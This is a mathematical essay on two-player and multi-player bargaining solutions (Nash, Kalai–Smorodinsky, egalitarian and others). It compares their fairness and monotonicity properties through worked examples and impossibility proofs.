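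The clearest defence of comparing the players' payoffs is a common currency. Rachmilevitch notes that if the players divide a resource and each one's payoff is the amount of money it would pay for its part, the payoffs are on a fixed, common scale. A designer who writes the reward functions of two agents can also make them comparable by deciding that a point for one agent matters as much as a point for the other. This decision reflects the designer's priorities and doesn't have to rest on any fact about the agents.

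Comparing players' rewards is meaningless when different people wrote them for different purposes. One firm might give its delivery robot a point per parcel while another gives its robot a point per cent earned, and the egalitarian solution would then treat a parcel as equal to a cent. With more players, one unusual scale can largely determine the result. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, gives formulas for three players who divide a pie and whose payoffs are a, b and c times their shares. The Nash solution gives each player a third of the pie. The egalitarian solution gives each a payoff of abc/(ab + ac + bc). If a and b are 1 and c is 0.01 because the third designer wrote rewards in hundredths, the third player gets about 98% of the pie and the other two get about 1% each. Software that normalises rewards during training also changes these factors.

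*Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that the Nash solution compares people by trading one person's percentage gain against another's percentage loss, although it does not compare how much each benefits. The solution also rewards the less risk-averse player, which the essay argues is not obviously fair. This objection has force against the Nash solution as a recommendation, but as a prediction the solution requires only that the players fear negotiations breaking down.

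Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, made the hidden comparison explicit. He accepts an outcome only if the players' payoffs can be rescaled so that their gains are equal and the sum of the gains is as large as possible. For two players, Nash's is the only scale-invariant solution that always passes this test. With payoffs 1 − t and √t, the Nash tariff of 1/3 gives 0.67 and 0.58. If we multiply the candidate's payoffs by 1.15, both payoffs become 0.67, and no other tariff gives a larger sum.

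The Nash solution also equalises gains, but it recalculates the exchange rate between the players' payoffs for each problem. In the X, Y, Z example, where outcome Z is worth 15 to each player, one unit of player 2's payoff counts the same as one unit of player 1's. When player 2's reward for X rises to 14 and the solution moves to (20, 14), each unit of player 2's payoff counts as 1.43 units of player 1's. The players' gains are still equal at the new rate, even though player 2's gain has fallen from 15 to 14. The egalitarian solution prevents such losses by holding the rate fixed.

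Even when payoffs are in comparable units, equality can mean different things. Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, compares equal gains with equal sacrifices, where each player gives up the same amount from its ideal payoff. When the Union's payoff is 2(1 − t), equal gains require a tariff of 2/3 and equal sacrifices require one of 1/3. He proves that, for two players, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always gives each player at least the smaller of its payoffs under these two principles. In this example, it selects a tariff of 1/2.

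Gains also don't show how well off the players would be without a deal. INET cites Amartya Sen's example of workers who accept terrible wages because the alternative is starvation. The Nash and egalitarian solutions both measure gains from that fallback, so neither corrects for how bad it is, whatever units are used.

### Choosing the weights

A defender of the egalitarian solution can reply that nobody needs a natural unit, because the players can choose weights, as the proportional solutions allow, and equalise weighted gains. In the tariff talks, this means choosing k. Since t = k/(1 + k), each tariff strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one k. A Union that argues for k = 1/2 is arguing for a tariff of 1/3, and a candidate that argues for k = 2 is arguing for a tariff of 2/3. In a single negotiation, then, a dispute over the weights is the same as a dispute over the tariff.

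Weights are more useful when the players agree on them once and keep them for later problems. If they agree before they know whose options will improve, strong monotonicity ensures that neither loses from any later enlargement of the feasible set, as long as the weights stay fixed. Rescaling each new problem so that each player's ideal gain is 1 resets the weights. Equalising gains on that scale gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which baker 2 went from 4 batches to 3 when more sugar arrived. With a batch fixed as the unit for both bakers, the egalitarian solution keeps them at 4 batches each and leaves the extra sugar unused.

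## Properties that no solution can combine

The egalitarian solution leaves the bakers' extra sugar unused, and its outcome depends on the units of payoff. Both drawbacks come with strong monotonicity. Every strongly monotone rule wastes payoff in some problems, and no strongly monotone rule that is symmetric and weakly Pareto optimal is independent of units. A few small feasible sets are enough to prove each claim.

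### Strong monotonicity and Pareto optimality

Let disagreement be worth (0, 0), and compare three feasible sets:

- the wide rectangle of all non-negative pairs up to (1, 0.5);
- the tall rectangle of all non-negative pairs up to (0.5, 1);
- the two rectangles together with all lotteries between them, which adds a slanted edge where the payoffs sum to 1.5.

The only Pareto-optimal point of the wide rectangle is (1, 0.5), so a Pareto-optimal rule must select it. In the tall rectangle, the rule must select (0.5, 1). The combined set contains both rectangles, so strong monotonicity requires the rule to give each player at least 1 there. Those rewards would total at least 2, but no agreement in the combined set totals more than 1.5. Therefore, no rule satisfies both Pareto optimality and strong monotonicity.

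The proof doesn't use symmetry or scale invariance, so favouring one player does not avoid the impossibility. For example, serial dictatorship is Pareto optimal, but it too can lower player 2's payoff when the feasible set grows.

On the same sets, a strongly monotone rule must leave some payoff unused. Player 1's payoff in the wide rectangle and player 2's payoff in the tall one can add up to at most 1.5, because the combined set must give each player at least as much and its payoffs sum to at most 1.5. A Pareto optimal rule would give them a total of 2, so at least 0.5 units go unused across the two rectangles. The egalitarian solution selects (0.5, 0.5) in both and leaves 1 unit unused.

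The clash arises only because some feasible sets have horizontal or vertical edges. If we exclude those sets, the egalitarian solution satisfies both conditions.

### Strong monotonicity and scale invariance

The tariff triangle contains all non-negative pairs with x₁/2 + x₂ ≤ 1. Adding the mirror-image constraint x₁ + x₂/2 ≤ 1 reduces it to a kite with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1).

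1. The kite is symmetric, so symmetry and weak Pareto optimality require (2/3, 2/3).
2. Halving player 1's payoffs makes the triangle symmetric, with solution (1/2, 1/2). By scale invariance, the solution in the original units is (1, 1/2).
3. The triangle contains the kite, so strong monotonicity requires player 2 to get at least 2/3 in the triangle. Player 2 gets only 1/2.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both move from (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 1/2). The egalitarian solution stays at (2/3, 2/3) because it ignores step 2.

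Dictatorial rules avoid the contradiction. If player 1 always gets its ideal payoff and player 2 always gets its disagreement payoff, the payoffs are (1, 0) in the kite and (2, 0) in the triangle, so neither player loses. Kıbrıs notes that such rules are scale invariant and strongly monotone. They are also weakly Pareto optimal and lack only symmetry. Gürsel Tapkı (2010), in *Decision Analysis in Competitive and Cooperative Environments*, describes strong monotonicity and scale invariance as incompatible in Nash's model, but this holds only with a further condition.

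That condition can be much weaker than symmetry. It is enough that both players gain something when they bargain over the triangle of pairs that sum to at most 1. Suppose the rule selects (p, 1 − p) there. By scale invariance, it selects (2p, 1 − p) in the tariff triangle and (p, 2 − 2p) in that triangle's mirror image. The kite lies inside both, so strong monotonicity gives player 1 at most p and player 2 at most 1 − p in the kite. But if p is strictly between 0 and 1, the point (p, 1 − p) is in the interior of the kite, so both players could do better, which violates weak Pareto optimality. So p must be 0 or 1, which means that one player gains nothing in the original triangle.

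### The Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, along with individual monotonicity, a weaker form of monotonicity that is compatible with the other three. Roth traces the rule to Howard Raiffa, who proposed it in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbitrator to settle two-player games. Kalai and Smorodinsky supplied the axioms in 1975 and proved that it is the only two-player rule that satisfies all four.

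The solution is individually monotone. Suppose the feasible set grows and player 2's ideal payoff stays the same. Player 1's ideal payoff is then at least as large as before, so if player 1's payoff fell, it would be a smaller fraction of that ideal. Player 2 always gets the same fraction of their ideal payoff as player 1 does, so player 2's payoff would fall too. Both would then be worse off than under the old agreement, which is still available.

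To see that no other rule works, take any rule F that meets the four conditions.

1. By scale invariance, we can choose units so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and both ideal payoffs are 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is then some point (k, k).
2. Free disposal puts (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the feasible set S. Let T be the smaller set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). It is symmetric, so F selects (k, k) in T.
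3. S contains T and has the same ideal payoffs, so individual monotonicity gives each player at least k in S.
4. The point (k, k) is Pareto optimal in S, so F must select it there too.

Step 4 holds because there are only two players. If k were less than 1 and player 1 could get more than k while player 2 kept k, some lottery between that agreement and (0, 1) would give both players more than k.

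In the X, Y, Z example with player 2's reward for X at 14, dividing all payoffs by 20 gives k = 1/1.3, or about 0.77, so any rule that meets the four conditions must select (15.4, 15.4). This proof adds options to a smaller symmetric set, whereas Nash's proof removes options from a larger one.

The theorem's proof uses only restricted monotonicity, because T and S have the same ideal payoffs. Every Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale invariant rule other than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution must therefore violate even that condition. One example is the equal-area rule, which Kıbrıs describes. It selects the efficient agreement at which the set of agreements better for player 1 has the same area as the set better for player 2. When player 2's reward for X rises from 0 to 14, the selected agreement moves from (15, 15) to (17, 14.9), so player 2 loses slightly.

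### What the compromise gives up

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a player does not lose when its own reward rises for an agreement it already preferred to disagreement, because the rise does not change the other player's ideal payoff. The other player can lose from the same change.

Suppose the feasible set is the unit square, so both players can have 1 at once. Now add an option worth M to player 1 and nothing to player 2.

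| M | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new option | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1.33, 0.67) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (2.29, 0.57) | (2, 0.67) | (1, 1) |
| 10 | (5.26, 0.53) | (5, 0.56) | (1, 1) |

With M = 2, the new edge runs from (1, 1) to (2, 0) and the ideal payoffs are 2 and 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky line x₁ = 2x₂ meets that edge at (4/3, 2/3), so player 2 loses a third of its payoff. The Nash solution stays at (1, 1) until M exceeds 2, and player 2 then still loses less than under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Midpoint domination limits player 2's loss to at most half of its original payoff.

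The X, Y, Z example shows the same thing. If player 2's reward for Y rises from 20 to 34, the Nash solution lowers player 1's payoff from 15 to 13.4 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lowers it to 11.5.

### A slip in tables of properties

Summaries of bargaining theory often describe the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as monotonic without specifying the kind of monotonicity. An appendix by Stastny and colleagues compares four rules on resource monotonicity, which they define as requiring that no agent end up worse off if the payoff for any policy profile increases. Their table wrongly lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as having this property. Suppose the policy profiles in a game are worth (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Raising player 1's payoff for the second profile from 1 to 2 produces the problem with M = 2, and player 2's payoff under the solution falls from 1 to 2/3.

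The entry is wrong even in the usual sense of the name, a condition about having more goods to share, because baker 2 lost output when more sugar arrived. The solution instead has individual monotonicity. The difference matters to a designer who raises one agent's rewards and wants to know whether the other agent could end up worse off.

The entry for the egalitarian solution also needs a qualification. Kalai's version is strongly monotone when players can throw payoff away. But Stastny and colleagues define the rule as maximising the smaller gain among Pareto-optimal agreements. With two players this is leximin, which, like every Pareto-optimal rule, is not strongly monotone.

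Labels add to the confusion. Vartiainen, for example, uses the name "individual monotonicity" for restricted monotonicity.

### Three or more players

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution combines Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity, but only for two players. Roth proved that with three or more players, no solution satisfies all of these properties. The proof does not use scale invariance.

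In a simple interpretation of his proof, two firms want a licence and a government will issue only one. The firm that gets it gains 1, the other gains nothing, and the government earns a fee worth 1 either way. With the government as player 3, the two agreements have payoffs (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Every efficient agreement is a lottery between these two, so a Pareto-optimal rule must give the government 1.

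Now suppose the government could also license both firms and waive its fee, giving payoffs of (1, 1, 0). All three ideal payoffs are still 1, so restricted monotonicity requires the government to get at least 1. But with free disposal the problem is now symmetric, and the three payoffs sum to at most 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality therefore require (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which contradicts restricted monotonicity.

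Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015), in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions*, showed that the result holds even without symmetry. The licence example is enough to see why. Remove each of the three agreements in turn:

- Without (1, 1, 0), the government gets 1 in every efficient agreement.
- Without (0, 1, 1), firm 1 does.
- Without (1, 0, 1), firm 2 does.

In each case all the ideal payoffs are 1. Restoring the missing agreement must not lower anyone's payoff, so each of the three players must get 1 when all three agreements are available. Their payoffs would then add up to 3, but only 2 is available.

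This construction is impossible with two players. If one player gets its ideal payoff in every efficient agreement, there is only one efficient agreement and it gives the other player its ideal payoff too, so they have nothing to bargain over.

For the original licence problem with free disposal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). It is only weakly Pareto optimal, because the government could get 1 without either firm losing anything. In Roth's version, which does not assume free disposal, the solution is the disagreement point, (0, 0, 0). Vartiainen's lecture notes state the Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem for any number of players, which Roth's result rules out.

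Imai's solution restores efficiency by raising the government's payoff to 1 once the firms have reached 1/2 each, as leximin would. When the double licence becomes available, the solution moves to (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) and the government loses a third of its payoff. The solution still satisfies his monotonicity condition only because the condition does not apply to such pairs of problems.

### When it matters who walks out

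Gürsel Tapkı proves that any strongly monotone, weakly Pareto optimal and continuous rule selects the last feasible point on a path rising from the disagreement point. For the egalitarian solution, the path is the 45-degree line. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and we double player 1's payoffs. The disagreement point doesn't move, so the path stays the same, but scale invariance requires the path to stretch. The only rising paths that every stretch leaves unchanged are the two axes, which correspond to the dictatorial rules. Adding more detail to the model removes this clash with scale invariance.

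The way to avoid this conflict is to use a richer model of disagreement, in which the disagreement payoffs rescale along with the other payoffs. In *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement*, Kıbrıs and Gürsel Tapkı let the disagreement payoffs depend on who breaks off the talks. For example, in the 2004 negotiations on reuniting Cyprus, international support for a deal was so strong that neither side wanted to be the one to refuse. In wage talks, a strike and a lockout can cost the two sides quite different amounts.

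Each player now has a better and a worse breakdown payoff, and the gap between them can serve as the unit for measuring that player's payoffs. The cardinal egalitarian rule starts from the players' better breakdown payoffs and raises both payoffs in proportion to the gaps until they reach the edge of the feasible set. Doubling a player's payoffs also doubles that player's gap, so the physical outcome does not change.

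In the tariff talks, let the Union's payoff be 2(1 − t), and suppose a breakdown gives the Union and the candidate (0, 0.1) if the Union walks out and (0.2, 0) if the candidate does. The Union's two breakdown payoffs differ by 0.2 and the candidate's by 0.1. Starting from (0.2, 0.1), the rule raises the Union's payoff twice as fast as the candidate's and reaches (1, 0.5), a tariff of one half. If we measure the Union's payoff as 1 − t instead, both differences are 0.1 and the tariff is still one half.

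On the kite, the same rule gives (0.8, 0.4), so both players gain when the kite is enlarged to the triangle. Step 1 of the impossibility proof no longer applies because the kite is symmetric but the breakdown payoffs are not.

Gürsel Tapkı shows that this rule is weakly Pareto optimal, symmetric, scale invariant and strongly monotone whenever some player's payoff from a breakdown in talks depends on who walks out. If two players also rank the two possible breakdowns in opposite orders, it is the only rule with all four properties.

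The rule responds oddly to changes in the fallback payoffs, as Gürsel Tapkı acknowledges. If the candidate's payoff from walking out itself rises from 0 to 0.05, its gap halves and its payoff from the agreement falls from 0.5 to 0.37. Small changes in tiny gaps can also have large effects. With a gap of 0.02 for the Union and 0.01 for the candidate, the tariff is one half, but it rises to two thirds if the Union's gap shrinks to 0.01. If neither side's payoff depends on who walks out, both gaps are zero, the rule is undefined, and the properties again cannot be combined. I find the rule more convincing as a proof that the conflict between the properties depends on Nash's single disagreement point than as a recommendation, because the size of these gaps has little to do with how the players should share the gains.

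### Solutions and their properties

The table covers two players with free disposal. "Weak" means that the rule is only weakly Pareto optimal. Serial dictatorship is the same as dictatorship, except that player 2 gets as much as it can while player 1 gets its ideal payoff. The utilitarian entries assume that only one agreement maximizes the sum of payoffs. With three or more players, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is only weakly Pareto optimal, and leximin and serial dictatorship no longer satisfy individual or restricted monotonicity.

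| Solution | Pareto optimality | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Strong monotonicity | Individual monotonicity | Restricted monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Weak | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
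| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Equal area | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dictatorship | Weak | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serial dictatorship | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

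## Should a bargaining solution be monotone?

The case for strong monotonicity rests on three premises:

- More is possible. The players can still make every agreement they could make before.
- Nobody's claim has weakened. Each player's fallback is the same, and no old agreement has become worse for anyone.
- A player whose claim is as strong as before should not get less when there is more to share.

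In the X, Y, Z example, the Nash solution selects outcome Z, which gives player 2 a reward of 15. When player 2's reward for X rises from 0 to 14, the solution switches to X, and player 2 gets only 14. If the premises are true, player 2 has a fair complaint. Chen and Maskin argue for preventing such losses because partners in a joint enterprise should all benefit from better technology, and because a partner who loses from someone else's improvement has a reason to sabotage it.

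The premise that more is possible holds whenever players can discard some of their payoff. Critics dispute the other two premises, or argue that protecting everyone requires giving up too much.

### Whether a claim can weaken

Before the change, moving from Z to X would have made player 2 lose all of its 15 units and player 1 gain only 5. After the change, player 2 loses 1 unit and player 1 still gains 5. If a player's claim to an agreement depends on how much it would lose by giving it up, player 2's claim to Z has weakened, although its fallback and its reward for Z are the same. The Nash solution fits this view when gains and losses are measured as percentages.

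Kalai and Smorodinsky thought player 2's claim was stronger, because player 2 can now get more whatever payoff player 1 insists on. Both descriptions of the change are accurate, so the dispute is about which fact should count. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* questions whether a player should get more for having a better ideal payoff, since fairness is about splitting the gains equally or according to power. This objection applies to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but not to the egalitarian one, which does not depend on ideal payoffs.

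A critic can also question whether player 2 has lost anything, since the 15 units are what it would have received in a different problem. A violation of strong monotonicity shows that something is wrong with the pair of agreements, but not which one is at fault. Player 2 may have been getting too much at Z. Monotonicity alone also does not ensure that a player does well. The proportional solution with weights 2 and 1 is strongly monotone, but it gives player 2 about 8.6 before the change and 10 after it, less than the Nash solution in both cases.

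The comparison is more persuasive when the players choose a rule before they know which problem they will face. Each player can then reasonably ask for a rule under which an improvement in its own rewards never makes it worse off.

### What the protection costs

When player 2's reward for X is 14, the players get a total of 34 under the Nash solution and about 30.8 under the egalitarian solution. Someone who did not know which player they would be could expect 17 from the first and 15.4 from the second.

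The gap can be much larger. Suppose the only agreement is worth (15, 15), and then another worth (1000, 14) becomes available. A strongly monotone rule that selected (15, 15) must still select it, because any other efficient agreement gives player 2 less. Compared with (1000, 14), player 1 gets 985 units less and player 2 gets one more. The Nash solution moves to (1000, 14) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about (938, 14.1).

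Adding up the players' payoffs requires comparable units, just as equalising them does. A critic therefore cannot consistently reject the egalitarian solution for comparing payoffs and also complain that it lowers their total. The critic can still make the second objection in percentages, however, because in any units, moving to the new agreement would multiply player 1's payoff by 67 and cut player 2's by 7%.

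The conflict disappears if the players can pay each other in something that both value at a constant rate. The payoffs then have the same sum everywhere on the frontier, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all divide the gains equally. Enlarging the feasible set never lowers that sum, so neither player loses. With such payments, each player in the X, Y, Z example would get 15 before the change and 17 after it.

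Without payments, the Nash solution still has a weaker guarantee. Rachmilevitch proved that, with two players, enlarging the feasible set never lowers both the total payoff and the worse-off player's payoff. When player 2 drops from 15 to 14, for example, the total rises by 4. If the smaller payoff is m and the total is s, the product of the payoffs is m(s − m), which rises with m and with s for m up to half of s. If either m or s fell and the other did not rise, the new agreement would have a smaller product than the old one, which is still available. The argument works in any units, because rescaling a player's payoffs does not change which agreement has the largest product.

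The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks this guarantee. Suppose both players can get a payoff of 1 at the same time. If an agreement worth (1.5, 0) becomes available, the solution moves from (1, 1) to (1.125, 0.75), which lowers both the total and the smaller payoff. The Nash solution stays at (1, 1).

With three players the guarantee fails for the Nash solution too. Suppose the only agreement is worth (10, 10, 40), and another worth (9, 20, 30) becomes available. The product rises from 4,000 to 5,400 because player 2's payoff doubles, which outweighs the smaller percentage losses of the other two. No lottery between the two agreements does better, so the players switch. The total falls from 60 to 59 and the smallest payoff from 10 to 9. Rachmilevitch showed that every rule that maximises a symmetric, strictly concave measure of social welfare meets the guarantee with two players but violates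 it in some problem with three or more. A defender of the Nash solution can therefore say that a player's loss always comes with a higher total or a higher smallest payoff when there are two players, but not when there are more.

### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Roth traced the Nash solution's failures of monotonicity to the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, so anyone who accepts those failures must either defend the axiom or derive the Nash solution without it.

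*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) attributes criticism of the axiom to Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, to Roth and to Thomson. Thomson asked why the compromise should not move against a player when the options that disappear are the ones that favour that player. The blog post *independence and implementation* (2011) points out that the axiom applies even when the only options removed are those that give one player more than the agreement and the other less.

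Cutting the tariff triangle so that the Union could get at most 1 was a change of this kind. The Nash solution stayed the same, although the cut reduced only the Union's possible rewards. Kalai and Smorodinsky make the same objection with an example in which options are added.

Nash's defence, according to the blog post, was that people usually lack information about which alternatives are truly available. A rule that depends on distant alternatives is sensitive to mistakes about them. Suppose player 2's reward for X is 0 and the players wrongly believe that outcome Y is worth 30 to player 2 instead of 20. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (15, 15) to (12, 18), although nobody proposes Y. The Nash solution stays at (15, 15). This is a good reason for an arbitrator with poor information to prefer the Nash solution, but it matters little when a game's designer has written down every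 reward.

Wolpert and Bono (2013), in *Predicting Behavior in Unstructured Bargaining with a Probability Distribution*, interpret the axiom as a statement about the person modelling the negotiation, who does not know how removing some outcomes would change the relative chances of the rest. They note that real bargainers reach many different outcomes in the same problem. They use probabilistic versions of Nash's axioms to derive a rule in which the chance of each outcome is proportional to the product of the players' gains, each raised to some power.

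Under this version, a player's expected payoff can still fall when that player's rewards improve. Suppose both powers are 1 and the players cannot use lotteries. When X is worth nothing to player 2, only Z has a positive product, so player 2 gets 15. Raising the reward for X to just 1 lowers player 2's expected payoff to about 13.9, whereas the ordinary Nash solution does not change until the reward exceeds 10. When X is worth 14, the players choose it with probability 0.55 and player 2's expected payoff is about 14.4.

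#### Reaching the Nash solution without the axiom

Vartiainen thought the axiom particularly suitable for an arbitrator. Mariotti disagrees in *Fair Bargains*, and quotes Ken Binmore's view that Nash's axioms make little sense as criteria for fair arbitration. Mariotti nevertheless defends the Nash solution as fair, using a principle from Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen that an agreement is unfair if both players would do better under another agreement with its payoffs swapped.

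This test requires comparing the players' payoffs. Mariotti supposes that such comparisons are meaningful but that the arbitrator cannot make them. The arbitrator therefore wants a choice that passes the test whatever the right units are. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always passes.

The Nash solution passes this test because swapping two payoffs does not change their product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can fail it. That solution is (15.4, 15.4) when X is worth (20, 14). If player 2's payoffs should really be 1.2 times as large, the agreement is worth (15.4, 18.5) and X is worth (20, 16.8). Swapping the payoffs of X then gives (16.8, 20), which is better for both players than the agreement.

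Mariotti notes that the egalitarian solution also meets his criterion if the players' payoffs are measured in the right units. His argument therefore favours the Nash solution only when nobody knows how to compare those payoffs.

Mariotti also shows that the axiom supports the egalitarian solution if players cannot use lotteries. Suppose a rule always selects a single agreement and satisfies symmetry, weak Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives. When X is worth (20, 12), the Nash solution selects X over Z. Adding an agreement worth (12, 20) makes the problem symmetric, so the rule must select equal payoffs, and the best equal payoffs are (15, 15) from Z. By independence, removing the added agreement should not change the choice, so the rule must select Z in the original problem too. This argument fails to rule out the Nash solution only if that solution may select several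 agreements at once.

#### Weaker versions

Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, applies independence of irrelevant alternatives only when all players have equal ideal payoffs in both problems. With scale invariance and other standard axioms, this leaves rules that express each player's payoff as a fraction of its ideal payoff and maximise a weighted product of the fractions. The weights can differ from one agreement to another. Equal weights give the Nash solution, and putting all the weight on the smaller fraction gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

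A rule in between might put three quarters of the weight on the smaller fraction. When X is worth (20, 14), this rule gives (16.7, 15), and player 2 never gets less than 15 however high its reward for X rises. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule for two players that satisfies restricted monotonicity, so this rule must violate that condition in some other problem.

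Nakada and Nakamura consider rules that can select several agreements. They keep the part of the axiom that critics usually attack, under which a selected agreement stays selected when other options are removed. They weaken the part that requires all the selected agreements to stay selected when the feasible set grows if any one of them does. Suppose a rule selects both an equal agreement and an unequal one with a higher total, and then a better equal agreement becomes available. The full axiom forbids dropping the old equal agreement while keeping the unequal one, even though that seems natural.

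Their rules replace one agreement with another only when the change is a clear enough improvement. One such rule requires the weighted product to rise for every weight on player 1 between 0.1 and 0.9. When X is worth (20, 14), moving from Z to X fails this test at a weight of 0.1, and moving from X to Z fails it at 0.9. Both agreements are therefore acceptable if lotteries are not allowed, and the rule does not determine whether player 2 should lose.

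Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, restricts the axiom for a different reason. Nash's axioms give different answers depending on whether the players describe the problem as gains over disagreement or as sacrifices from an ideal. If each player's gains are scaled so that the largest is 1, any rule that gives the same answer both ways must choose an agreement between the one with the largest sum of scaled gains and the one with the largest equal scaled gains. When X is worth (20, 14), that range runs from (20, 14) to (15.4, 15.4), so it includes agreements that leave player 2 worse off than before and others that leave it better off.

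Weakening the axiom can make the failure worse. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) combines a weak version, which both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions satisfy, with axioms that lead to relative utilitarianism. This rule divides each player's payoff by that player's ideal payoff and maximises the sum. In the X, Y, Z example both ideal payoffs are 20, so the rule selects the same agreements as the utilitarian rule, and player 2 can lose almost a third of its payoff.

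### When the payoffs come from dividing goods

Feasible sets in real negotiations often come from a stock of goods, which limits how the sets can grow. One baker lost output when more sugar arrived, but Youngsub Chun and William Thomson proved in *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* that when two players share a single good, neither loses from an increase in that good under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

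When two players divide a single good, neither gets less under the Nash solution if the stock grows. Suppose each player's payoff rises with its amount of the good, but by less and less. At the Nash solution, an extra unit would raise both players' payoffs by the same percentage, and this percentage falls as a player gets more. If the stock grew and player 1 ended up with less, player 2 would have more, so an extra unit would raise player 1's payoff by a larger percentage than player 2's. Moving some of the good from player 2 to player 1 would then increase the product of their payoffs, which the Nash solution maximizes.

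The result does not cover every efficient rule, since the well-known Perles–Maschler solution can hurt someone even with one good. Chun and Thomson also study the case where new people arrive but the stock does not grow. The Nash solution then spreads the burden over everyone already there if there is one good, but not always if there are more.

Increasing the stock of goods is different from increasing a player's reward for the same goods, which can hurt that player even when there is only one good. Suppose two bakers share 12 kg of flour. Baker 1 makes one loaf per kilogram. Baker 2 has customers for only 10 loaves and needs 0.6 kg for each. The Nash solution gives each baker 6 kg, so baker 1 makes 6 loaves and baker 2 makes 10. Then baker 2 gets a better oven, which makes 9 loaves from the first 3 kg and a tenth loaf from the next 3 kg. The Nash solution now gives 9 kg to baker 1 and 3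 kg to baker 2, so each makes 9 loaves. Baker 2 makes one loaf fewer with the better oven because giving up 3 of its 6 kg now reduces its output by only one loaf.

The egalitarian solution also gives each baker 9 loaves after the purchase. Before the purchase, it gives each baker 7.5, while the Nash solution gives 10 loaves to baker 2. A critic can plausibly say that the first Nash agreement was the unfair one.

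The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can hurt one baker when the other's rewards increase. Suppose both bakers make one loaf per kilogram and each has customers for only 6 loaves, so each gets 6 kg. If baker 1 then finds customers for as many loaves as it can bake, the solution gives baker 1 8 kg and baker 2 only 4 kg. The Nash and egalitarian solutions still give each baker 6 kg.

#### Chen and Maskin's theorem

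Chen and Maskin's technological monotonicity forbids losses only when everyone's payoff from each amount of goods rises or stays the same. They prove that this weaker condition, together with Pareto optimality and a weak form of symmetry, still leads to equal payoffs. Weak symmetry means that two agents with identical payoff functions get equal payoffs. The theorem covers problems whose frontier has no flat stretches.

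The proof goes from the original problem to a symmetric one and back:

1. Let (v, v) be the point on the frontier where both agents have equal payoffs. Raise agent 2's payoff function until a division without lotteries reaches (v, v), in such a way that the frontier does not change.
2. Construct a separate problem in which both agents have the same payoff function and (v, v) is efficient. Weak symmetry and efficiency give each of them v there.
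3. Choose a lower payoff function for each agent, below both the shared function and that agent's function from step 1, such that the agents can still reach (v, v). The two lower functions can differ. Technological monotonicity gives each agent at most v, and efficiency requires exactly v.
4. Raise the functions to those of step 1. Technological monotonicity gives each agent at least v, and (v, v) is efficient, so both get exactly v.
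5. Now return to the original functions, which are no higher than those of step 1. Each agent gets at most v, and efficiency requires exactly v.

An equal split of the goods meets the weak symmetry condition and technological monotonicity. It is inefficient when a larger scale of production is more productive, since the agents may then do better by tossing a coin for all the goods. Chen and Maskin note that their theorem rules out the obvious repair, which is to start from the equal split and share any further gains equally.

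The repaired rule can leave one agent worse off when the other's payoffs improve. For example, two agents share one unit, and each gets x² from an amount x. Half the unit gives each of them 1/4, and a coin toss for the whole unit gives each an expected 1/2, so the rule selects (1/2, 1/2). If agent 1 instead gets x from an amount x, the equal split gives (1/2, 1/4). The payoffs in any efficient agreement still sum to 1, so sharing the remaining 1/4 equally gives (5/8, 3/8). Agent 2 drops from 1/2 to 3/8 because the change raised only agent 1's payoff from the equal split, which is the rule's starting point.

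When players divide a single good and each additional unit raises their payoffs by less, the equal split is efficient and satisfies all of Chen and Maskin's conditions. The impossibility results do not apply to it because it depends on who gets which goods, not just on the feasible payoffs. In the oven example, it leaves both bakers with 6 kg and the same number of loaves as before. This is the simplest way to avoid the conflict, but it works only when there is a good to divide.

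Chen and Maskin also suggest a way to equalise payoffs without judging who is better off. Each bargainer assigns a value of 1 to the best outcome it could have under any possible technology. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets the scale by the best outcome in the current problem, so the scale changes whenever a player's prospects do. Chen and Maskin's scale stays fixed, but the players must agree in advance on which technologies are possible.

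### What human bargainers do

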